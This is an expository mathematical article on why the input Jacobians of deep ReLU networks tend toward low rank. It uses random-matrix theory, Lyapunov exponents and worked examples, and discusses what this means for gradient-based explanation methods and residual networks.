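# Low-rank Jacobians in deep ReLU networks and the validity of local linear explanations

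## How a ReLU network is linear around each input

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input, given by a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. That matrix is the input Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs.

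Many methods for explaining a network's decisions use this local formula. For an image classifier, they compute the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel and show the result as a heatmap. In deep networks, though, a few directions tend to dominate the Jacobian, accounting for most of the output's sensitivity to the input. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) describes networks where this happens, with a single direction left in the limit of great depth. A Jacobian dominated by one direction assigns nearly the same derivatives, up to scale, to every output, so explanations computed from it may look alike whatever the decision.

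The suspicion combines three possibilities. The network's own Jacobian may have low rank. An explanation method may produce a low-rank result through its own arithmetic, whatever the rank of the network's Jacobian. A linear explanation may fail, regardless of rank, because someone applies it outside the region where the linear formula holds. Distinguishing these possibilities takes some algebra, most of it elementary.

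### Gates and the product formula

Let $h_0 = x$ be the input. Layer $\ell$ multiplies the previous layer's activations by a weight matrix $W_\ell$ and adds a bias vector $b_\ell$ to get the pre-activations $z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$. It then applies the ReLU to each entry, which gives $h_\ell = \max(0, z_\ell)$. The ReLU multiplies a unit's pre-activation by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise. This factor is the unit's gate, and the gates of all units in the network form the input's activation pattern.

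Put the gates of layer $\ell$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D_\ell$, and the ReLU becomes a matrix multiplication, $h_\ell = D_\ell z_\ell$. The last layer, $L$, has no ReLU. In a classifier its outputs are the logits, the raw scores of the classes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Substituting each layer into the next gives one long nested expression, and multiplying it out separates the part that contains $x$ from the part that does not:

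$$f(x) = Jx + c, \qquad J = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

$$c = b_L + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} K_\ell\, b_\ell .$$

Here $K_\ell$ is the left-hand part of the product for $J$, from $W_L$ up to and including $D_\ell$. These are the factors that a bias added in layer $\ell$ still has to pass through on its way to the output.

Up to here this is bookkeeping at a single point, since the gates still depend on $x$. The linearity comes from what happens nearby. Pre-activations vary continuously with the input, so if none of them is zero at $x$, a small enough move leaves all their signs, and hence all the gates, as they were. Then $J$ and $c$ do not change either, and

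$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) + J\delta$$

holds exactly, with no remainder term. It follows that $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives. For a smooth curved function the same equation would only be an approximation that improves as $\delta$ shrinks. For a ReLU network it is an identity, right up to the point where some gate flips.

The argument fails where a pre-activation is exactly zero. The usual convention sets the gate to 0 there, which can give a wrong derivative. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) gives the example $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 1$, which equals $x$ everywhere. At $x = 1$ both pre-activations are zero, so both gates are set to 0 and the formula returns slope 0 and constant 1. The output is correct, but the slope should be 1. The paper also shows that the inputs where the product can differ from the true Jacobian all lie on finitely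 many hyperplanes, so an input drawn from a continuous distribution almost never lies on one.

The entry of $J$ in row $k$ and column $i$ can also be written as a sum over all paths from input $i$ to output $k$ that pass only through units whose gates are on, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. This form is often more convenient. Armenta uses it to extend the formula to networks that are not simple chains, such as those with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of a layer, adds one more matrix of zeros and ones.

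### What counts as a region

A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network's Jacobian is constant. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) use this definition in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent. They give an example of a network with two inputs and six hidden units that has seven activation patterns but computes a function with only three linear pieces. Five of the patterns occupy an area of the plane, and the other two occur only on half-lines.

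Patterns can outnumber pieces because a gate may flip without affecting the output. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the simplest case, in which a whole layer is off, so the gates below it no longer matter and several neighbouring patterns share one linear function. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats such coincidences as negligible, arguing that they occur only for a set of parameters of measure zero. This seems too strong, because if every pre-activation in a layer is well below zero, the layer stays off when the weights change slightly, so the exception holds on a set of parameters with positive measure.

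Defining a region by its Jacobian avoids the difficulty, since only the derivatives matter for an explanation. The drawback is that such a region need not be convex. The inputs that share an activation pattern always form a convex set, because each gate only adds a linear inequality, but a region defined by its Jacobian can combine several of these sets.

### A network small enough to check by hand

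Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two logits and no biases:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first hidden unit responds to the sum of the inputs and the second to their difference. At $x = (2,1)$ the pre-activations are 3 and 1, both units are on, and $D_1$ is the identity. The Jacobian is then simply

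$$J(x) = W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $J(x)\,x = (7, 5)$, the two logits. At $x' = (1,2)$ the pre-activations are 3 and $-1$. The second unit is off, which deletes the second row of $W_1$ from the calculation, and

$$J(x') = W_2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with logits $(6, 3)$.

The lines $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 = -x_2$ divide the input plane into four regions. Where only the second unit is on, the Jacobian has rows $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-2)$, and where both units are off, the Jacobian is zero. All four regions are wedges with their tip at the origin. This is typical of networks without biases, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every pre-activation by the same number and flips no gate. The absence of biases also makes $c$ zero, so $f(x) = J(x)\,x$. On the line $x_1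 = x_2$, the formulas on either side agree because $f$ is continuous. For example, both give $(6, 3)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$.

### Measuring how close a matrix is to rank one

A matrix maps the vectors of length one to an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, possibly flattened. The singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ are the half-lengths of its axes, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions. For $J(x)$, the principal directions are the two input coordinates. Raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the logits by $(3, 3)$, and raising $x_2$ by one unit changes them by $(1, -1)$. The lengths of these two vectors, 4.24 and 1.41, are the singular values. Changing $x_1$ moves both logits equally, so only $x_2$, the direction with the smaller singular value, changes the difference between them.

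The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. $J(x)$ has rank 2 and $J(x')$ has rank 1. The rank of $J(x')$ could not be higher, because the rank of a product never exceeds the rank of any factor, and one factor of $J(x')$ is a gate matrix with a single 1 on its diagonal, which has rank 1. More generally, the rank of the Jacobian is at most the number of active units in the hidden layer with the fewest.

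However, rank is nearly useless as a practical measure. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call it ill-posed because a tiny change in a matrix's entries can alter it. If the ReLUs in the example network are replaced by "leaky" ones, which multiply negative pre-activations by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, the singular values at $x'$ go from 3.16 and 0 to about 3.16 and 0.02. The function barely changes, but the rank doubles from 1 to 2. A common remedy is to count only singular values above some threshold, but the resulting rank then depends on the threshold chosen.

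Two continuous measures do better. The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, scales the singular values so that they sum to one and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\operatorname{erank}(J) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square:

$$\operatorname{srank}(J) = \frac{\sum_k s_k^2}{s_1^2}.$$

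Both equal 1 for a rank-one matrix and reach the full dimension when all singular values are equal. Scaling the matrix by a nonzero constant changes neither. For the leaky network at $x'$ they are 1.04 and 1.00, as expected for a matrix that is effectively rank one.

| | $x = (2,1)$ | $x' = (1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | on, on | on, off |
| Rows of the Jacobian | $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ | $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ |
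| Logits | 7 and 5 | 6 and 3 |
| Singular values | 4.24 and 1.41 | 3.16 and 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 1.75 | 1 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 1 |

In the column for $x$, the matrix is almost of rank one by its stable rank, 1.11, but closer to full rank by its effective rank, 1.75 out of a possible 2. The stable rank squares the singular values, so a direction one third as strong as the leading one adds only a ninth. The stable rank never exceeds the effective rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025) notes, but it can be much lower. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a large matrix in which each singular value is half the previous one. It has full rank and a stable rank of at most 4/3, while its effective rank works out to about 4. A claim that a network's Jacobian "has low rank" therefore means little until one knows which measure it uses. Haas and colleagues avoid choosing between these measures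 by tracking the ratios of consecutive singular values. "Close to rank one" is best understood in the same way, as meaning that the second singular value is small relative to the first.

Unlike the continuous measures, exact rank cannot rise when another matrix joins the product. Everett (2026) uses this fact in *Transforming Rank* to explain why a plain network's Jacobian loses rank with every layer, though she mainly measures effective rank. Extending the explanation to effective rank needs a separate argument. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise the stable rank to its maximum. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 has stable rank 1.06, but multiplying it by one with entries 1 and 4 gives four times the identity, which has stable rank 2. A layer can therefore undo the imbalance in singular values that earlier layers created. If deep products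 still become imbalanced, the reason must lie in how the weights and gates of real networks align.

### What an explanation takes from the Jacobian

A first-order attribution scores each input feature using the gradient of one output. The simplest uses the gradient itself, or its square. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that this explains changes in the output, such as what would make an image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car. Gradient × input partly explains the latter by multiplying each partial derivative by the value of its feature. In a ReLU network without biases, these scores add up exactly to the logit. At $x = (2,1)$, the first logit has scores $(6, 1)$, which sum to 7, and the second has scores $(6, -1)$, which sum to 5. The paper derives the same scores from a Taylor expansion around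 a root point, a reference point in the same linear region as the input.

With biases, the sum falls short of the output by $c$, which can be the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, discuss $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$. The output is 1 but the derivative is 0, so gradient × input gives the only feature a score of zero. They also prove that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no map with one score per feature can both depend on the input only through its linear region and determine the output when combined with the input. This is because a linear function of $d$ features has $d + 1$ parameters, while the map has only $d$ scores. This defect of gradient explanations does not depend on the rank of $J$ or the depth of the network.

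The rank of $J$ matters when comparing the gradients of different logits. The gradient of logit $k$ is row $k$ of $J$, and a single row has rank at most one. The Jacobian of a network with one output therefore has rank at most one at any depth, but this doesn't make its gradient uninformative. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, starts from a vector $v$ of weights on the outputs and returns $v^\top J$, so explaining each class means starting from a different $v$. If $J$ has rank one, every $v$ gives a multiple of the same vector. At $x' = (1,2)$, the scores for the two logits are $(2, 4)$ and $(1, 2)$, so a heatmap that scales its colours to the largest score would look the same for both.

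In the region around $x'$, both logits depend on the inputs only through $x_1 + x_2$, so accurate explanations of the two can differ only in scale. However, some methods that alter the backward pass replace the factors $D_\ell W_\ell$ with matrices that have only positive entries. Sixt and Landgraf cite an earlier finding that products of such matrices quickly approach rank one. These methods can therefore give the same explanation for two classes even at an input like $x = (2,1)$, where the true Jacobian has two clearly different rows. The Jacobian $J$ and its rank describe the network only within the region around the input, which can be very small in deep networks.

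When an explanation is reported to be affected by low rank, we still need to know whether the matrix product that loses rank is the network's own Jacobian or one that the method substitutes for it, how fast the rank falls as layers are added, and what the explanation loses as a result.

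## A plain network with random weights

A plain network is a chain of layers without skip connections or normalization. Before training, its weights are independent random numbers, usually Gaussian with mean zero. The Jacobian is then a product of random matrices. Mathematicians have studied such products since about 1960, and their theory explains why the singular values separate and at what depth.

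A layer can undo this separation only if it stretches most in the directions that earlier layers shrank, which random layers seldom do. A two-dimensional example is enough to show their average effect.

### A circle stretched again and again

Take 2 × 2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, ignoring the gates for now. The first matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and each further matrix turns that ellipse into another. Suppose that after several steps the ellipse is long and thin, with unit vectors $u$ along its long axis and $v$ along its short one. Because the ellipse is almost a line segment, the next matrix $W$ multiplies the length of the long axis by approximately $\lVert Wu \rVert$, the length of a random vector with two Gaussian coordinates. The vector $Wv$ has the same distribution as $Wu$, but only its component at right angles to $Wu$ contributes to the width of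 the ellipse. The component along $Wu$ slides points lengthwise. The length of the short axis is therefore multiplied by approximately the length of a Gaussian vector with one coordinate.

A vector with one random coordinate is typically shorter than a vector with two. The average logarithms of the two lengths differ by exactly $\ln 2$, so a typical layer halves the ratio of the short axis to the long one, and ten layers shrink it about a thousandfold. Some layers make the ellipse rounder, but the logarithms add up across layers, and over many layers the average determines how fast their sum grows.

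The same reasoning works for a sphere in $n$ dimensions. The longest axis of the ellipsoid grows by a factor equal to the length of a Gaussian vector with $n$ coordinates, the next axis by the length of one with $n-1$, and so on down to one coordinate. In a wide layer, removing one coordinate barely changes the length, so neighbouring axes separate slowly, while axes far apart in the order separate fast.

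### Lyapunov exponents

Let $s_{i,L}$ be the $i$-th singular value of a product of $L$ random layers. Its Lyapunov exponent is the average growth of its logarithm per layer in the limit of great depth:

$$\gamma_i = \lim_{L \to \infty} \frac{1}{L} \ln s_{i,L}.$$

In 1960 Furstenberg and Kesten gave general conditions under which this limit exists for the largest singular value. The multiplicative ergodic theorem, which Oseledets proved in 1968, covers all the singular values. Under its conditions, the exponents are the same for almost every draw of the random matrices. In the two-dimensional example, $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2 = \ln 2$.

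If $\gamma_1 > \gamma_2$, the ratio $s_{2,L}/s_{1,L}$ shrinks exponentially with depth and the product approaches rank one. The theorems do not guarantee such a gap. For example, a product of random rotations maps the sphere to a sphere at any depth, so all its exponents are zero. Networks designed for dynamical isometry, which means keeping all singular values near one, make use of this property. The theorems also do not give the size of the gap, which determines whether the effect appears in a network of realistic depth.

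ReLU networks raise two further problems. The gates depend on the weights, so the layers are not independent. A gate of zero also makes its layer's matrix non-invertible, whereas the classical theory usually assumes invertible matrices.

### Why the gates behave like coin tosses

A unit's gate is on exactly when the dot product of its weights and the incoming activations is positive, so the gates in a layer depend on the weights of that layer and every layer below it. Hanin and Nica (2018) prove in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* that this dependence does not affect the distribution of the Jacobian's singular values.

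Their proof uses sign flips. Consider one unit with incoming weights $w$ and incoming activations $h$, and no bias. Its row in the matrix $DW$ is $w$ if $w \cdot h > 0$, and zero otherwise. If a fair coin decided the gate instead, the row would still be $w$ half the time, but $w \cdot h$ would be negative as often as positive. Multiplying the actual row by a random sign removes this difference, because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. The weights of the next layer are symmetric around zero as well, so they can absorb the random signs without any change in their own distribution. Carried through the network, the argument leaves one set of random signs $\eta$ at the outputs:

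$$\operatorname{diag}(\eta)\, J \;\overset{d}{=}\; D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1 .$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. On the right-hand side, each gate is on with probability 1/2, independently of the weights and the other gates. Flipping the sign of an output doesn't change the singular values, so the singular values have the same distribution in the network and in the coin-toss product. In a classifier, the last layer has no ReLU, so its weights also absorb the signs and the equality holds without the sign factors.

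The result holds at any width and depth, provided the weights and biases are independent and their distributions are symmetric around zero and give no single value positive probability. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) introduces the same independent gates as an approximation for very wide networks and checks it by experiment, but for symmetric weights the equivalence is exact. The main restriction is that it applies to one fixed input. The Jacobians at two inputs share the same weights, and the theorem does not describe how they vary together.

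### The exponents of a gated product

Haas and colleagues study a network in which every layer has $n$ units and Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and each gate is on with probability $p$, independently of everything else. This is the random ReLU network when $p = 1/2$, by Hanin and Nica's equivalence, and a purely linear network when $p = 1$.

The trouble with singular layers is more than technical. In each layer there is a chance of $(1-p)^n$ that all gates are off at once. An infinitely deep product contains such a layer sooner or later, and from there on the Jacobian is zero. For $n = 128$ and $p = 1/2$ the average wait is about $10^{38}$ layers, so the event is irrelevant in practice, but it ruins the limit that defines the exponents. Haas and colleagues therefore redraw the gates of any layer in which fewer than $r$ are on. With Gaussian weights, the rank of the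 product is almost surely the smallest number of active gates in any layer, so it never falls below $r$. (Leaky ReLUs avoid the problem, since they never multiply by zero. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) derives integral formulas for Lyapunov exponents on the condition that both slopes are non-zero.)

Their theorem states that, almost surely,

$$\frac{1}{L}\ln s_{i,L} \to \gamma_i \quad (i \le r), \qquad \gamma_1 > \gamma_2 > \dots > \gamma_r .$$

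For $i > r$ the limit is minus infinity, because a layer with exactly $r$ active gates eventually occurs. Since the inequalities are strict, every ratio $s_{i+1,L}/s_{i,L}$ with $i < r$ tends to zero, and the product approaches rank one. The existence of the limits depends on extending a textbook theorem from invertible matrices to products that never vanish. Haas and colleagues report that the known proof carries over, but they do not write out the adaptation. This gap matters little for Gaussian weights, because successive layers stretch a given vector by independent factors, and the law of large numbers gives its growth rate.

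The exponents have an explicit formula. If $T$ is the number of active gates in a layer, then

$$\gamma_i = \ln(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\psi\!\left(\frac{T-i+1}{2}\right)\right].$$

Here $T$ follows the binomial distribution with parameters $n$ and $p$, restricted to values of at least $r$. The digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and for large arguments it behaves like a logarithm.

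The formula follows from the ellipsoid picture. A layer with $T$ active gates sends $i$ perpendicular unit vectors to $i$ independent Gaussian vectors with $T$ non-zero coordinates. These span a volume equal to the length of the first vector, times the distance of the second from the line through the first, times the distance of the third from the plane through the first two, and so on. The product of the $i$ largest singular values grows at the same rate as this volume, so $\gamma_i$ is the average logarithm of the $i$-th factor. That factor has the same distribution as the length of a Gaussian vector with $T-i+1$ coordinates, and the average logarithm of that length is the expression for $\gamma_i$ with $T$ held fixed.

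The weight scale $\sigma$ enters only through the first term, which is the same for every $i$. Initializing at the wrong scale therefore makes the whole Jacobian explode or vanish without changing the ratios of its singular values. Dadoun and colleagues found that in a network of width 256, the largest singular value shrank exponentially with depth at a weight variance of $0.5/n$, grew exponentially at $4/n$, and grew slowly at $2/n$; rank loss would be the same in all three cases.

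### The sign of the finite-depth correction

Real networks have finite depth, so Haas and colleagues also calculate how far the expected logarithms lie from their limits. Their theorem gives this correction as $(d_{i-1} - d_i)/L$, where $d_0 = 0$ and $d_i = -\mathbb{E}\log|\det \Omega^{i,i}|$ is a non-negative constant that depends on the width. Here $\Omega^{i,i}$ is the upper left $i \times i$ block of a random orthogonal matrix. For the largest singular value, the printed correction is $-d_1/L$, which is negative.

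That cannot be right. The largest singular value is at least $\lVert Ju \rVert$ for any unit vector $u$. For a fixed $u$, each layer multiplies the length by an independent factor whose average logarithm is $\gamma_1$, so the expected logarithm of $\lVert Ju \rVert$ is exactly $\gamma_1 L$. The expected logarithm of $s_{1,L}$ can't be smaller, and its correction must be positive. The derivation in the paper's own appendix leads to the opposite sign from the one in the theorem:

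$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\ln s_{i,L}\right] = \gamma_i + \frac{d_i - d_{i-1}}{L} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\right).$$

The size of $d_1$ has a simple explanation. When $J$ is close to rank one, it stretches $u$ only through the component of $u$ along the most sensitive input direction. In $n$ dimensions that component is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $s_{1,L}$ is much larger than $\lVert Ju \rVert$. The average excess of its logarithm works out to

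$$d_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left[\psi\!\left(\frac{n}{2}\right) - \psi\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)\right],$$

about 3.06 for $n = 128$, or a factor of 21 in the singular value itself. At depth 20 this adds 0.15 to the growth per layer. The exponent $\gamma_1$ is only about $-0.004$ for $p = 1$ and $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, so the correction swamps it. This fits Haas and colleagues' observation that the measured growth rates converge slowly.

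Haas and colleagues tested the theory on random products of width 128 with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, using $p = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, without redrawing any gates. At depth 20 they compared the 64 largest singular values with the formula, with and without the correction. They also followed the 30 largest values through a product of depth 100 with $p = 0.5$, where the logarithms changed linearly with depth, as expected if the exponents are constant. They present these results as plots without error values, and the captions repeat the reversed sign. The test is therefore better evidence for the exponents than for the correction.

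### Two speeds of rank loss

*On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices* (2013) gives an expansion showing that $\psi(x)$ is close to $\ln x - 1/(2x)$ for large $x$. In a wide layer, the number of active gates stays close to its mean, $np$. These two approximations make the exponents simple enough to compare.

For the two largest singular values, the arguments of $\psi$ differ by 1/2, and

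$$\gamma_1 - \gamma_2 \approx \frac{1}{2np}, \qquad \frac{s_{2,L}}{s_{1,L}} \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{L}{2np}\right).$$

For the singular value at position $an$, where $a$ is a fraction between 0 and $p$,

$$\gamma_1 - \gamma_{an} \approx \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{np}{np - an}, \qquad \frac{s_{an,L}}{s_{1,L}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{a}{p}\right)^{L/2}.$$

The bulk of the singular values shrinks relative to the largest at a rate that depends only on depth, whereas the rate for the second singular value depends on the ratio of depth to width.

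Take $n = 128$, $p = 0.5$ and $L = 20$. The second singular value is then about $e^{-20/128} \approx 0.86$ of the largest. The 32nd sits at $a = 1/4$, where the ratio is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. Such a Jacobian is far from rank one, yet most of its directions contribute almost nothing. The effective rank, calculated from the same formula for all positions, shows the decline with depth:

| Depth | Second singular value / largest | 32nd singular value / largest | Effective rank |
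|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.001 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.46 | below $10^{-14}$ | 3.5 |
| 500 | 0.02 | below $10^{-14}$ | 1.1 |

All these figures are large-depth estimates. They use the exponents alone, without the finite-depth correction, so the rows for depths 10 and 20 are rough.

By depth 20, the Jacobian's effective rank has dropped to about a quarter of its starting value. The exact rank hardly reflects this decline: it still averages about 53, compared with 64 active gates in a typical layer.

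This network would need about 300 layers, more than twice its width, to bring the second singular value down to a tenth of the largest. At width 1,000 it would need about 2,300 layers. Random plain networks of ordinary shape are therefore not close to rank one, although by the theorem they approach it in the limit. Gates speed this up. With $p = 1/2$, a network of width $n$ loses rank like a linear one of width $n/2$.

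### Wide networks of moderate depth

The exponents describe a network whose depth goes to infinity while its width stays fixed. Most networks are much wider than they are deep, so the opposite limit, with fixed depth and infinite width, may seem more natural for them. Hanin and Nica stress that the order of the limits matters for individual singular values, and they study networks whose depth and width grow together.

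They find that for a random ReLU network with equal layer widths and Gaussian weights of variance $2/n$, $\log \lVert Ju \rVert^2$ is approximately Gaussian, with mean $-\beta/2$ and variance $\beta = 5L/n$. This agrees with Haas and colleagues' formula, which gives $\gamma_1 \approx -5/(4n)$ at the same weight variance. The spread, like the lag of the second singular value, depends on the ratio of depth to width. At depth 20 and width 128, the length of $Ju$ typically varies between random draws by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

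For fixed depth and infinite width, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, calculate the whole distribution of singular values. They use free probability, a theory of how the spectra of large independent matrices combine. At weight variance $2/n$ the squared singular values of a Gaussian ReLU network have mean 1 at any depth and variance $2L$. A constant mean is thus compatible with growing imbalance. If $k$ of the $n$ squared values were equal and the rest zero, a mean of 1 and a variance of $2L$ would require

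$$k = \frac{n}{2L+1}.$$

By this measure, a network of width 128 and depth 20 has about three significant directions. This is smaller than its effective rank of 15 partly because the measure, like the stable rank, is based on squared singular values. At fixed depth, the number of significant directions grows in proportion to the width.

Their equations also provide a check on the large-depth estimates. The largest squared singular value approaches

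$$\min_{m>0} \frac{(1+m)(1+2m)^L}{m},$$

which is roughly $2eL$ for a deep network and 109 at depth 20. (Dadoun and colleagues state that the norm itself grows in proportion to $L$ at this weight variance. On this calculation it is the squared norm that does so.) The largest singular value is then about 10.4. The value a quarter of the way down the order, where the 32nd of 128 would be, comes out at about 0.002. Their ratio is 0.0002, five times smaller than the estimate of 0.001 from the exponents. Both calculations have the bulk collapsing within 20 layers, and the exponents understate how far it has fallen.

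In the limit of infinite width, the ratio of the second singular value to the largest tends to one, because the leading values crowd together at the upper edge of the distribution. *Bulk and soft-edge universality for singular values* (2014) establishes that, for products of a fixed number of complex Gaussian matrices without gates, the spacing at this edge follows the same local pattern as in classical random matrices. The estimate $\exp(-L/(2np))$ also tends to one in this limit. At width 128 and depth 20 it gives 0.86. The finite-depth correction would halve this to 0.43, but it assumes that the singular values are far apart, which they are not here. The true ratio probably lies between these two values. At depths of several hundred layers the correction does apply, and it lowers the depth at which the ratio reaches a tenth from about 300 layers to about 200, which is still well above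 the width of 128.

### Does the distribution of the weights matter?

The formula for the exponents assumes Gaussian weights, but practitioners often initialize with uniform weights. Universality theorems extend results from Gaussian weights to more general ones, but they cover some singular values more fully than others.

Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, give a result for the bulk of the singular values in products without gates. The matrices are square, with independent entries from one distribution that has mean zero, a fixed variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. When the variance is $1/n$, the values $s_i^{2/L}$ spread out evenly between 0 and 1 as depth and width grow, whatever their relative rate. The singular value at position $an$ is therefore close to $(1-a)^{L/2}$, which is the bulk formula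 with $p = 1$. The bounded density condition excludes weights restricted to a few values, such as $+1$ and $-1$. Hanin and Jiang note that a product with such weights has exactly rank one with positive probability once its depth is exponential in $n^2$.

Their theorem bounds the error in the overall distribution of singular values. A single singular value contributes only $1/n$ to that distribution, less than the error the theorem allows, so the theorem does not determine how fast the second singular value shrinks relative to the first. At fixed width the exponents depend on the weight distribution, and Hanin and Jiang list the universality of the local spacings as an open problem. Hanin and Nica's result offers some reassurance about the leading growth, since it includes gates and holds for symmetric weight distributions with finite moments, and the particular distribution affects $\beta$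 only through a term from the first layer. However, it concerns the length of $Ju$ for one vector at a time and gives no ratio between singular values.

Gates are easier to include when the depth is fixed. Dadoun and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of a product with half-on gates approaches the Gaussian value as the width grows. Their theorem covers independent weights without extreme outliers, Gaussian weights with very weak correlations, and suitably rescaled sparse networks. In *Genus Expansion for Non-Linear Random Matrix Ensembles with Applications to Neural Networks*, Muça Cirone, Hamdan and Salvi (2024) credit the proofs of convergence for the full distribution of singular values to Pastur (Gaussian weights), Pastur and Slavin (non-Gaussian weights), and Collins and Hayase (orthogonal weights). Their own theorem gives all the moments of the limit and allows sparse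 weights, but it covers only polynomial activation functions. For ReLU they offer numerical evidence.

Orthogonal weights keep every singular value at exactly one in a network without ReLUs. Pennington and colleagues find that with ReLUs, the variance of the squared singular values grows as $L$ for orthogonal weights, compared with $2L$ for Gaussian weights, so the ReLUs alone are enough to make the spectrum uneven.

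All of these estimates require the weights to have a mean of zero, so they do not apply to the products of positive matrices that some explanation methods create. Those products lose rank much faster.

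## Networks with skip connections and normalization

The Jacobian of a plain network loses rank because each layer multiplies it by a matrix that stretches some directions more than others. A designer can counter this by making every layer stretch all directions equally, which is very hard with ReLUs, or by letting part of the signal bypass the layers, as almost all modern deep networks do.

### Keeping every singular value near one

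A network has dynamical isometry when all singular values of its Jacobian are near one, whatever its depth. The usual rule for choosing the weight scale doesn't guarantee this, because it keeps only the mean square of the singular values near one. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, found that deep networks with dynamical isometry learn orders of magnitude faster than those without it, and that ReLU networks cannot have it.

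Isometry requires orthogonal weight matrices, because any spread in the singular values of the weights grows with depth and no activation function can damp it. It also requires nearly every unit to have a slope close to 1 or −1. Suppose the weights are orthogonal and the activation function has slope 1 with probability $p$ and slope 0 otherwise. At the weight scale that keeps their mean at one, the squared singular values of an $L$-layer Jacobian then have variance

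$$L\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right).$$

This stays bounded only if $p$ approaches 1 as the depth grows. With the "hard tanh" function, which is linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside, $p$ can approach 1 because smaller pre-activations leave more units in the linear range. With the ReLU, pre-activations are positive half the time at any scale, so $p$ stays at 1/2 and the variance equals the depth.

Pennington and colleagues (2018) show that moving the ReLU's kink away from zero, as in $\max(0, x + \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, allows a network with orthogonal weights to reach isometry, but only if very few gates are off. At depth 100, holding the variance to 1/4 requires $p \approx 0.9975$, or one closed gate in 400, and such a network is nearly linear. Everett mentions another option from earlier work, the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. It gives perfect isometry but drives the representations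 of different inputs together.

These calculations treat the gates and the weights as independent in the sense of free probability. Yang (2020) proved in *Tensor Programs III* that this is valid for random networks of any architecture as their width goes to infinity. The proof does not cover trained weights.

### What a skip connection adds

A residual network consists of blocks that add something to their input instead of replacing it:

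$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \beta f(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The function $f$ is the branch, usually one or two weight matrices with an activation function, and $\beta$ is the branch scale. The vector $h$ that runs through all the blocks is the residual stream. If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the branch in block $\ell$, the whole stack has the Jacobian

$$J = (I + \beta J_L)(I + \beta J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + \beta J_1).$$

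It is still a product, but each factor now contains the identity matrix $I$, which has full rank. A 2 × 2 example shows how much that helps. Let every branch have the Jacobian

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $B^2 = 0$, two plain layers of this kind would have a Jacobian of zero. With skips and $\beta = 1$, three blocks give $(I+B)^3 = I + 3B$, whose singular values are 3.30 and 0.30. The rank is still 2, but the ratio of the second singular value to the first has fallen from 0.38 after one block to 0.09. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio after three blocks is 0.74. A skip connection can therefore preserve the exact rank while the matrix still gets closer to rank one with each block, though this happens more slowly when the branch is smaller.

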